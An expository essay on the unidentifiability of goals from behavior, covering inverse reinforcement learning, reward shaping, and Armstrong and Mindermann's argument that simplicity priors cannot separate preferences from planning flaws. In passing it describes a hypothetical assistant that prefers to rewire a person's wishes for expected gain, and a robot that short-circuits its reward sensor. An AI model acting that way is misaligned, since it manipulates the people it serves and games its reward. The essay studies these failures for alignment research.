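# Why behavior alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its planning limitations

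## What has to be inferred when goals are read from behavior

An agent's behavior depends on its goals and on how well it plans to achieve them. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often infer goals from behavior, but the same behavior usually fits more than one combination of goals and planning ability. A shopper who never saves may care little about the future, or may care about it but plan badly. An AI agent that fails at a task may lack the skill for it, or may be skilfully pursuing a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this problem for human preferences and argued that no amount of observation resolves it without some further assumption.

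The setting starts with an *environment*, which consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every action in every state. The environment contains no goals. The agent's *policy* specifies what it does in every state, including states it may never reach. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving a numerical value to each action in each state. A *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π, and p contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function together make up a *planner-reward pair*, which is one candidate explanation of the policy. The pair is *compatible* with the policy if it produces exactly that policy.

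A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine it uniquely. A quantity can therefore be unidentifiable even when there is no shortage of observations. Anyone who watches an agent for long enough can count how often it takes each action in each state, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that under mild conditions these frequencies converge on the true policy. They ask how much an observer who knows the policy can conclude about the reward function, which is also the question here.

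### A fork with two paths

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Path A gives a reward of 0.3 at the first step and 0 at the second. Path B gives 0 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. Call this reward function R. The agent takes path A. It has no further choices to make, so this choice is its whole policy.

A planner that looks only one step ahead would choose A under R, because it compares A's 0.3 with the 0 from B's first step and doesn't consider the 0.9 from B's second step. A second reward function, R', is the same as R except that B's second step gives a reward of 0.1. A planner that looks two steps ahead under R' compares 0.3 with 0.1 and also chooses A.

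| | With R | With R' |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that looks one step ahead | takes A (0.3 against 0) | takes A (0.3 against 0) |
| Planner that looks two steps ahead | takes B (0.3 against 0.9) | takes A (0.3 against 0.1) |

The agent's behavior rules out only one of the four pairs, R with the longer-sighted planner. Which of the other three is correct matters considerably to anyone who wants to help the agent. If R is right, the agent is losing 0.6 by its own standards and would benefit from advice. If it is a two-step planner with R', it has made no mistake, and following the advice would leave it 0.2 worse off.

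### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, a policy that earns a high total reward under a reward function its designer supplies. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. As Cao and colleagues recount, Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, so their definition already assumed that the agent plans optimally.

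A system can copy an agent's behavior without inferring its goals. This well-established technique, usually called imitation learning, does not assume that the agent is good at what it does, and for the same reason it cannot correct the agent. A system that copies the agent at the fork keeps taking A even if R is the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann list the cases in which a reward function is worth having: when the learning system must outperform the people it learned from, when it must work in new environments, and when someone needs to interpret what it is doing. Inferring a reward function from behavior also helps when goals are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, gives the example of driving, where a designer may find it hard to state exactly how the things a driver cares about trade off, but a competent driver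 can demonstrate it.

Economists also want to predict behavior in new environments. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. Because the tax had barely changed, past data contained almost no evidence of how people would behave under a lower one. The researchers therefore estimated what Danish drivers want, then computed what drivers with those wants would do under other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on gas would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue, and reduce pollution. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of route preferences estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. Route recommendations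 based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Both applications need the right reward function, or at least one that gives the right answers in the changed setting. Ng and Russell already regarded degeneracy as the key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which is compatible with every policy because an agent with no preferences cannot make a mistake. At the fork, an observer who knows that the agent is an optimal two-step planner learns only that A's total reward is at least as high as B's. With the other rewards held fixed, B's second step could give a reward of 0.1, 0.29, or −1. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects an answer, but the agent's behavior is equally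 consistent with the other reward functions in the set.

### Rescaling and shaping

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, does not change what an optimal planner chooses. Amin and Singh (2016) compare this to measuring money in dollars or cents in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If four states have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), then subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and it makes no sense to ask which of the two the agent really has.

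An observer can learn a little more from a noisily rational agent than from an optimal planner. An optimal planner's choices show only which path is better, while the frequencies of a noisy planner's choices also show by how much. *Noisy rationality* means that the agent chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total value of taking an action and continuing from there, and λ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the agent at the fork is noisily rational over two steps, with R' and λ = 0.1. The totals are 0.3 and 0.1, so the agent takes B about 12 percent of the time. Doubling all the rewards lowers this to about 2 percent. An observer who knows λ can therefore infer the scale of the rewards, but one who does not know λ cannot tell larger rewards from less noise.

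The second ambiguity is less obvious, and more troublesome. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (the usual name for it is a potential), and form a new reward function

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Shaping, which Ng and two co-authors introduced in 1999, adds βE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to the reward for taking action a in state s. Here Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state, s' is the next state, and E is the average over the next states that the action might lead to. The discount factor β is the weight the agent puts on the next step relative to this one. Shaping adds βΦ(s') to the reward when the agent heads to s' and subtracts Φ(s') when it leaves, which is the same amount after discounting. Over a whole course of action these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every action available there. Shaping therefore changes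 neither the ranking of the actions nor the differences between their values, so an optimal planner and a noisily rational one both keep their policies.

On the fork, set β = 1, start from R', and let Φ be 0.4 in the state just after the agent has taken B, and 0 elsewhere. Taking B now pays 0.4 at once, and its second step pays 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. The total is still 0.1. A noisily rational agent still takes B about 12 percent of the time, and yet the two reward functions describe quite different tastes, one for an immediate pleasure with a cost to follow and one for a small delayed gain. (The cancellation needs a planner that looks far enough ahead to see the repayment. A one-step planner would see 0.4 against 0.3 and switch to B.)

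How much room does shaping leave? Cao and colleagues answer this exactly for a noisily rational agent whose environment, discount factor and λ are all known to the observer. Pick any function v on the states, as arbitrary as one likes. Then there is exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the agent's expected total from each state s onward, counting the bonus for randomness that this way of modelling noise includes:

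f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − βE[v(s')] + v(s).

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. If v is set to zero everywhere, for example, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability, and every choice looks like a preference for immediate reward. The policy shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that attraction is immediate and how much comes from where the action leads.

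### What more environments can settle

Amin and Singh divide these ambiguities into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers reward functions that would lead an optimal agent to behave identically in every possible environment, along with the zero reward, which no experiment can exclude. *Experimental unidentifiability* covers reward functions that predict the same behavior in the environment where the agent was observed but different behavior in another. They regard the representational kind as superficial, which seems right for rescaling. The experimental kind arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments.

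Their example is a maze in which the agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. The agent's behavior in the original maze fits both explanations. Moving the walls can reveal that y attracts the agent, and a further arrangement shows that the agent prefers y to x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

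Shaping is experimental in this sense, at least when rewards depend only on states and actions, as they do here. Suppose the second stretch of path B is closed off, so that the path ends after one step. Under R', B then gives no reward, and the noisily rational agent's share of B choices falls from 12 to about 5 percent. Under the shaped version of R', taking B still gives a reward of 0.4, nothing later offsets it, and the share rises to about 73 percent. The two reward functions now lead to opposite predictions, although no observation of the open fork could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust state the general point that rewards that differ by shaping yield the same behavior under the original transition probabilities but in general not under others. This is consistent with the 1999 result that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, because there the reward may also depend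 on the state in which the agent lands. The 0.4 is then a reward for arriving on the second stretch, so it disappears when that stretch is closed off.

Econometricians often remove the free numbers by assuming that the reward of one designated action in each state is already known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls this a normalization and not a restriction, because it excludes no behavior. Rawat and Rust think it "far from innocuous". On the fork, someone who assumes that B's second step has a reward of 0 would conclude that taking B has an immediate reward of 0.1. This fits the open fork perfectly, but it predicts that the agent will still take B 12 percent of the time on the closed fork, when the true figure under R' is 5 percent. Kang's description is fair as long as the reward is used only in the environment it came from, but the main reason for wanting a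 reward function was to use it elsewhere.

A second environment can replace the declaration. Cao and colleagues prove that if a noisily rational agent with a fixed reward function acts under two discount factors, or in two environments whose transitions differ enough, then the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. The two forks are too simple to determine the whole reward function, but they do determine the disputed reward. The log odds of B against A are −2 at the open fork and −3 at the closed one, and the difference multiplied by λ is 0.1, exactly the reward for B's second step under R'. With real data, small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the inferred reward when the two environments are nearly alike.

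An optimal agent's choices show only how it ranks its options, so more environments are necessary, though surprisingly few if the experimenter can build any environment. Amin and Singh's procedure, for rewards that depend on the state alone, first finds the agent's best and worst states by letting it choose between pairs. For each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble on ending up in the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The experimenter can run these comparisons for all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the precision required. For an optimal agent with R', such gambles would place B's second payment a third of the way from 0 to A's 0.3, but would not reveal the figures 0.1 and 0.3 themselves, since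 those depend on the units.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. They also consider an experimenter who can only add and remove walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. They tried 100 randomly generated mazes one at a time, with several settings of the standard method for choosing among reward functions compatible with the agent's behavior. Even the best result misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They also prove that, when the experimenter can choose a series of mazes, picking the maze at each stage that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of remaining reward functions comes close to the best possible series.

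All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two. It arises when the agent's planner is unknown as well as its goals, and it may persist no matter how many environments the observer tries.

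## What remains open when all behavior is known

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of the same paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) assume that the observer knows the environment, including all its transition probabilities, and the agent's whole policy. This observer can already predict what the agent would do in every state, so more observation would not help settle what the agent wants. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

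The only restrictions in the formal setup are that states and actions are finite in number, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and policies involve no randomness. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies.

### Every reward function fits every policy

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so it and R are together compatible with the policy. On the fork, this planner takes path A when A is worth more, when B is worth more, and when A gives a reward of −1 at every step.

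Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial. It works because a planner specifies what the agent would do under every reward function, including those it doesn't have, while the observer sees only what the agent does under one, unknown reward function. Suppose the only candidates at the fork are R, under which B's second step gives a reward of 0.9, and R', under which it gives 0.1. A planner then specifies a choice between A and B for each reward function, so there are four possible planners and eight planner-reward pairs. Seeing the agent take A eliminates four of the eight pairs. Two of the remaining pairs contain R and two contain R', so an observer who began with equal confidence in all eight still considers R and R' equally likely.

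Behavior does rule out some planners. A planner that always takes B could not produce the observed policy under any reward function. A planner that correctly looks two steps ahead is still possible, but only with reward functions that make A at least as good as B. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same pattern in an earlier study by Owain Evans and two co-authors, who inferred people's tastes and planning flaws together from simulated choices between restaurants. One of its conclusions was that the agent either makes very noisy choices or is unaware of its own inconsistency over time. But a reward function that barely distinguishes the restaurants can have the same effect as a noisy planner, so the conclusion restricts the combination of planner and reward function without determining the reward function.

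### Three degenerate pairs and a change of sign

Some compatible pairs are *degenerate*, meaning they reproduce the policy without explaining it. The three most important ones are all easy to build on the fork.

| Planner | Reward function at the fork | Why the agent takes A | How well the agent does by its own standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes A whatever the rewards | 0 for A, 0 for B | It would take A under any rewards | It has nothing to gain or lose |
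| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for A, 0 for B | 1 is more than 0 | It never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for A, 0 for B | −1 is less than 0 | It always does the worst it can |

The same construction works for any policy in any environment, using a reward function R_π that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. A greedy planner with R_π reproduces the policy exactly, and so does an anti-greedy planner with −R_π. A fully rational planner that looks all the way ahead is also compatible with R_π, because no policy can earn more than 1 per step. On this reading, someone who keeps locking himself out of his house wants to be locked out. A preference for simple explanations does not remove these pairs, because the planner that is indifferent to reward contains a complete copy of the policy,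 and so does R_π.

The change of sign between the last two rows of the table is an instance of something more general. For any planner p, define its opposite −p as the planner that treats each reward function the way p treats the negative of it: (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

because the two minus signs cancel. Whatever pair explains a policy, the pair with both signs reversed explains it equally well. Unlike the degenerate pairs, a reversed pair keeps all the structure of the original. If p is hasty in the morning and overvalues whatever is close by, −p has the same habits and applies them in the service of the opposite goal.

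If the agent at the fork has reward R and plans only one step ahead, it takes A for the immediate 0.3 and misses B's 0.9, so it loses 0.6. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner's objective produces the same choice. Under −R, A gives −0.3 at the first step, while B gives 0 at the first step and −0.9 at the second. The reversed planner seeks the lowest immediate reward, so it takes A. It doesn't look far enough ahead to see that B would give a lower total, so it ends up 0.6 better off. A helper who steers the agent to B raises its reward by 0.6 if the first account is right and lowers it by 0.6 if the second is.

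### How badly a helper can do

Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a bound on how much harm a helper may do. The helper has studied the agent, has some idea of what the agent wants, and acts on its behalf, perhaps in a different environment with the same states and actions. V(π, R) is the expected total reward of the helper's policy π under R. The regret of π under R is the highest expected total reward any policy could achieve under R, minus V(π, R).

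Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). The policy that is worst under R is therefore the best under −R, which gives

regret under R = (highest total under R) − V(π, R)

regret under −R = V(π, R) − (lowest total under R).

Adding the two lines cancels V(π, R), so the two regrets sum to the difference between the highest and lowest totals, whichever policy the helper chooses. Lowering the regret under R raises the regret under −R by the same amount, and at least one of the two must be half the difference or more. For the reward function that makes this difference greatest, the difference equals the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. The helper's worst-case regret is therefore always at least half of that maximum. Every reward function is compatible with what the helper observed, so the observations rule out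 neither R nor −R, and the bound holds however long the helper watches.

On the fork, each of the two steps is worth between −1 and 1, so a path is worth between −2 and 2. A helper who commits to path A risks a reward function under which A is worth −2 and B is worth 2, for a regret of 4. Committing to B carries the same risk with the values reversed. A helper who chooses by a fair coin flip would get 0 on average in either case, where the best possible is 2, so its maximum regret is 2, half as much. Any bias in the coin raises that maximum. Taking A 70 percent of the time, for example, raises it to 2.8. (Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem for policies without randomness, but the same argument applies to a coin flip.) The strategy with the lowest maximum regret therefore ignores everything the helper has seen the agent do.

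This is a worst case, and a helper may do much better in practice. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the NeurIPS conference, where it appeared, made a related complaint that researchers already knew their methods might not recover the true reward function, and that the methods perform well enough anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that such methods can do well on well-specified problems. But averaging over R and −R doesn't help unless the helper has some reason to favor R. If it considers them equally likely, every policy has an expected total reward of zero, and the helper has no grounds for giving advice.

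An earlier source for the regret theorem is *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied a learning system whose observed rewards may be distorted. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In each state, an unknown *corruption function* converts the true reward into the one the robot observes. Everitt and colleagues proved that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. Their proof also works by reversal. It replaces each true reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − r, and replaces the corruption function with one that undoes this swap before applying the original distortion. The robot observes exactly the same rewards in both cases,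 but its true total rewards over t steps in the two cases add up to t. So the robot can't tell whether baking cakes is the true source of reward and the shower reading a malfunction, or the reverse.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their own theorem as analogous to this one. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why it was analogous rather than identical, since the unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown corruption function. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer raised the paper's score on other grounds but kept this view. The reviewer seems right about the bound, because both proofs rely on the evidence being the same for a reward function and its reverse. The paper's argument about simplicity is newer, and the reviewer wanted the authors to emphasize that instead.

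### More environments

Amin and Singh's experimenter, who can build any environment, recovers the reward function of an optimal agent almost completely. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that no number of environments would be enough to do this for an agent of unknown rationality. This is because an observer can always describe several environments as one. For example, the observer can combine the open fork and the closed fork, where path B ends after one step, into a larger environment in which each state also records which fork it belongs to. The agent's two policies then become one policy in the larger environment, and the proof already covers every policy in every environment. A state can also record other circumstances, such as the hour, what has happened so far, or whether somebody is watching.

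Amin and Singh require the reward function to stay the same from one environment to the next, which rules out some planner-reward pairs but not all. Suppose an agent takes A at the open fork and B at the closed one. A greedy planner compares only the immediate rewards of A and B, so if those are the same at both forks, it must choose the same path at both. The greedy pair therefore fails for this agent, as does the anti-greedy pair. But an indifferent planner can still return A for one fork and B for the other. Changing the signs of both planner and reward also still works, because −p with −R takes the same action as p with R in every environment, even with R fixed. The requirement is also itself an assumption about what the agent cares about, and some people do enjoy a thing in one setting and dislike it in another.

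Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose entire algorithm is known. The agent can press either of two buttons, and it starts by pressing the first. An outsider controls a third button, X, and each time the outsider presses it, the agent switches to the other button. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and X overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it has wanted to press the second button all along, and X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or perhaps it is always rational, and X changes which button it enjoys. Observing the agent before and after X is equivalent to observing it in two environments, and all three accounts fit its behavior in both.

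A reader of Armstrong's essay replied that the question is biological, and that if pressing X lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness, then X has damaged the agent and the first account is correct. A doctor may well approach a human patient this way. But the approach relies on a standard of healthy functioning that the algorithm doesn't contain, and someone who values things that lower their fitness could reasonably reject that standard.

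The ambiguity can give a system that acts on its best guess about a person's wishes a reason to change those wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can rewire a person to pursue a new reward function. The assistant is nearly certain that the person's true interests would stay the same, but it assigns a small probability to the new wishes becoming the true ones. Suppose a fully rational person at the fork takes B and receives 0.9 under R. The assistant could rewire this person to follow a new reward function under which B gives a reward of 1 at each step. If the new wishes count with a probability of 1 percent, rewiring has an expected value of 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.911, which is slightly more than 0.9. The assistant therefore prefers to rewire the person, even though the person takes B either way. The incentive is far larger for a person who wrongly takes A.

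### Are these planners too absurd to worry about?

Nobody believes that people are indifferent to everything or systematically seek what they hate. Another reader of Armstrong's essay argued that a single everyday act is enough to dismiss such accounts. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. A reward function with its sign reversed implies that he wanted to stab himself, and a reward of zero implies that he didn't mind either way, so he concluded that both are wrong.

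They are surely wrong, but making the sandwich doesn't refute them. The reversed pair also predicts the sandwich, since its planner reliably avoids what its reward function favors. To rule them out, the reader adds his knowledge that he didn't want to be stabbed. Almost everyone would grant this, but it is an extra premise about how his choices relate to his wishes.

A few premises of this kind are enough to exclude the absurd pairs. If the agent would act differently if its wishes were different, that rules out the indifferent planner. If it is neither always right nor always wrong by its own standards, that rules out both the fully rational planner with R_π and its opposite. A single preference that the observer accepts as genuine is enough to choose between the remaining pair and its reversal. Armstrong gives much the same list in his reply, but he objects that a vast number of other reward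 functions remain, and that ruling them out one at a time would amount to writing the right one by hand. The reader answered that his own test removes whole regions of reward functions and that further tests would shrink the rest.

The fork has four rewards. If each can take one of 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 194,481 possible reward functions, and about 18 premises that each rule out half of the remaining candidates would leave one. An environment with 1,000 rewards would require about 4,400 such premises. A bolder premise, such as that the rewards depend on only three features of the situation, could rule out most of the candidates at once, but if it were false, it would rule out the true reward function too. Everitt and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. The natural premise that observed rewards are always close to the true ones failed in all of their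 examples, so they assumed instead that some states are safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Under those assumptions, learning systems that tried to correct for corruption could still suffer nearly the maximum regret.

In the fork example, the short-sighted agent with R and the far-sighted agent with R' are both ordinary, so we cannot choose between them by rejecting one as absurd.

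### "Is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no set of statements about what is the case entails a conclusion about what ought to be the case, unless one of the premises already connects the two. The agent's behavior is the "is", and its reward function is the "ought" because it sets the standard by which the agent's actions count as successes or mistakes. The planner connects them by describing how the reward function influences what the agent does. Without some assumption about the planner, the reward function can't be inferred from behavior.

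The comparison fits the form of the argument better than its subject. A person's wanting coffee is ordinarily a fact about them, and we can believe it without thinking they ought to have coffee. If an agent really does contain a reward function and a planner, then which ones it contains is also a fact, though its policy doesn't reveal it. The comparison is stronger where there is no such fact. As the reader with the kitchen knife also suggested, if an agent was not built from a planner and a reward function, then no way of dividing it into the two is the true one, though some are more useful than others. This may be true of human beings. Whether we count a person's fondness for a third drink as a wish or a lapse may depend partly on what we think a wish is.

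Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a *normative assumption*, meaning any assumption that separates two planner-reward pairs which produce the same policy. Observation can't supply it, because both pairs predict the same behavior. In their example, a spelling bee contestant asked to spell "normative" begins "N, O, A", then swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. To nearly anyone watching, he wanted to spell the word correctly and failed. But the swearing and blushing are part of the same policy, and an indifferent planner reproduces them along with the misspelling. They are evidence of a mistake only if the observer assumes that embarrassment indicates a gap between what people wanted and what they did. That assumption is plausible but needs careful handling, because a machine that took the absence of embarrassment as its goal might conclude that the contestant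 should never enter a spelling bee.

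## Why preferring the simplest explanation does not settle it

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, does not remove the need for a special assumption about embarrassment. An observer could use it to choose the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with an agent's behavior, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this can't reliably identify what any agent really wants. They conjecture that for human beings it gives the wrong answer.

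### Measuring simplicity

Their measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object in some fixed programming language. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. K(π) denotes the complexity of a policy, and K(p,R) the complexity of a planner-reward pair. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^−K, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight.

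Results like the ones in the previous section are called no-free-lunch theorems, after a 1997 proof by Wolpert and Macready that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A simplicity prior usually avoids the problem. Suppose a sequence begins 0101010101 and we want to predict the next digit. Half of all possible continuations start with 0 and half with 1, so an observer who weights them equally learns nothing from the pattern, however long it runs. A simplicity prior makes 0 more likely, because "keep alternating" is a shorter program than "alternate ten times and then stop". Simplicity priors work well in practice because real data tend to come from processes of limited complexity.

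In this example the two hypotheses predict different digits, so the next digit will show whether the simpler one was right. Compatible planner-reward pairs, however, all predict the same behavior, so no observation will change the prior odds between any two of them.

### Why the degenerate pairs are among the simplest

Any program that outputs a compatible pair of planner and reward function becomes a program for the policy once we add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function". The policy is therefore at most one short instruction more complex than the pair, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

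The three degenerate pairs come close to this limit because each consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, such as a loop over the actions or a change of sign.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the policy takes 10,000 bits. Applying a planner to a reward function takes 20 bits. Wrapping the policy as an indifferent planner takes 30 bits, and adding the zero reward takes 10. Turning the policy into the reward function R_π takes 50 bits, and adding the greedy planner takes 40. Reversing both signs takes 30 bits.

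| Compatible pair | Complexity in invented bits |
|---|---|
| Any pair whatever | at least 10,000 − 20 = 9,980 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | at most 10,000 + 30 + 10 = 10,040 |
| Greedy planner, R_π | at most 10,000 + 50 + 40 = 10,090 |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | at most 10,090 + 30 = 10,120 |

Whatever the simplest compatible pair turns out to be, all three degenerate pairs are within 140 bits of it.

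Armstrong and Mindermann make this exact by defining a *c-reasonable* language as one in which none of four conversions ever raises the complexity of a pair by more than c bits. The conversions turn a pair into the indifferent pair for the same policy, the greedy pair, the anti-greedy pair, or the original pair with both signs reversed. The invented language is 140-reasonable because its longest conversion extracts the policy (20 bits), builds the greedy pair (90) and reverses the signs (30). Converting the simplest compatible pair therefore gives a degenerate pair at most c bits above the minimum.

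The definition also covers the change of sign. Reversing both signs adds at most c bits. It also removes at most c bits, because reversing them again restores the original pair. If the true pair takes 13,000 bits in the invented language, the pair with the opposite reward function takes between 12,970 and 13,030.

A difference of 30 bits is small next to 13,000, but under a weight of 2^−K it amounts to odds of about a billion to one. So a simplicity prior, taken literally, may strongly favor one sign over the other. But which sign it favors can depend on notation. For example, suppose a route-finding program picks the route with the lowest total of travel time and tolls. Its shortest description may well be a planner that minimizes and a function that adds up time and tolls. If that function is read as the reward, the program gets more reward for longer travel times and higher tolls, yet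 always chooses the route with the least reward. The sensible reading, in which the planner maximizes and the reward function has a minus sign, takes slightly longer to describe.

### Other ways of measuring simplicity

The greedy pair is short but slow. To choose among 1,000 actions, the planner evaluates R_π once for each, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. We might therefore measure an explanation's complexity by its running time as well as its length. One such measure, due to Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length, so a thousandfold slowdown adds only about 10 bits. Another adds the number of steps itself. If the policy takes 5,000 steps to run, the greedy pair's running time then adds about 5 million.

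Neither measure affects the indifferent planner much, because it never uses its reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann keep the greedy pair fast too, by giving the planner access to the reward function's source code so that it can detect a wrapped copy of the policy and run it once. They only sketch the proof, and the trick is rather contrived, but the indifferent pair alone is enough for the argument.

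Counting the complexity of only one part of the pair doesn't help. If only the reward function counts, the zero reward is the simplest, and if only the planner counts, the greedy planner takes almost no bits to describe. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a pair that splits the 10,000 bits evenly. We can build one by dividing the states into two groups, then storing the policy for one group in an indifferent planner and the policy for the other in a reward function like R_π.

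Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's essay when it reappeared in a series on value learning, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularization, the machine learning term for penalizing complicated models. He still finds the proof suggestive. In practice, a researcher usually fits a planner from some fixed family and penalizes extreme settings. If the family contains no indifferent planner, the researcher ruled out that explanation by choosing the family, not by penalizing complexity.

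### Is the true explanation more complicated?

None of this shows that the true pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. If it took 9,980 bits, it would be the simplest of all. But Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that, for human beings, a planner-reward pair that people would endorse as an account of someone's wishes and mistakes is not close to the minimum complexity in a reasonable language. They argue for this claim but don't prove it. A proof is difficult partly because "a pair people would endorse" has no formal definition, and writing one would largely solve the original problem.

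Their argument starts from what such a pair contains. It determines what the person does and also how far each choice falls short by the person's own standards. For the degenerate pairs this record of mistakes is trivial, because the shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same at every step. For the true pair it is presumably intricate. A general rule about complexity shows what that implies. *Kolmogorov complexity* obeys a chain rule, which *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives as

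K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x) + O(log K(x,y)).

Here K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and the last term is small. Let x be the policy π and y the record of mistakes m. The true pair yields both, so its complexity is at least about K(π) + K(m|π). If describing the mistakes takes 3,000 bits given the policy, the true pair needs about 13,000, and the simplicity prior favors the indifferent pair by a factor of about 2^2,960. But if a short program can compute the mistakes from the policy, the true pair could be as simple as any. Conjecture 9 therefore depends on the size of K(m|π).

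Armstrong and Mindermann offer three kinds of evidence that the true pair of planner and reward is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the same policy. The first is the intricacy of human biases. In experiments on anchoring, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of the effect for each person and each product. This shows that the true pair is complex, but a person's policy is complex for the same reasons. Any program that reproduces the policy must also reproduce the effect of the digits on what the person would pay for chocolate. The true pair could need extra bits only to specify that this effect is a mistake and that paying more for better chocolate isn't.

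*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later restatement, makes the stronger claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than the whole policy. A reader doubted this, since behavior also contains a lot of information. The reply was that "people always do what they want" explains all behavior and is strictly simpler than any account with biases in it. But this reply assumes the conjecture. That explanation needs a reward function built from the policy, and if the shortest program for the policy happens to run through a biased planner, the explanation contains that planner too and is slightly longer than the account with biases.

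The evidence about human judgment bears more directly on K(m|π). A 1984 study by Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. If different judges find different mistakes in the same policy, the policy alone doesn't determine which verdict is right, and specifying one requires extra information.

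The amount of extra information needed is hard to estimate. Picking one pair out of a thousand takes only 10 bits, while 3,000 bits is equivalent to 3,000 independent yes-or-no judgments. That many is plausible if each bias must be judged separately in each kind of situation, but nobody has counted. A helper might also do well with any pair that sensible people accept, in which case only the simplest of those pairs matters.

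Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behavior. Economists came closest with *revealed preference*, which treats whatever people choose as what they want, but it counts every failure as a success. The only weakness I see in this evidence is that a simple method could exist and still be too hard to find.

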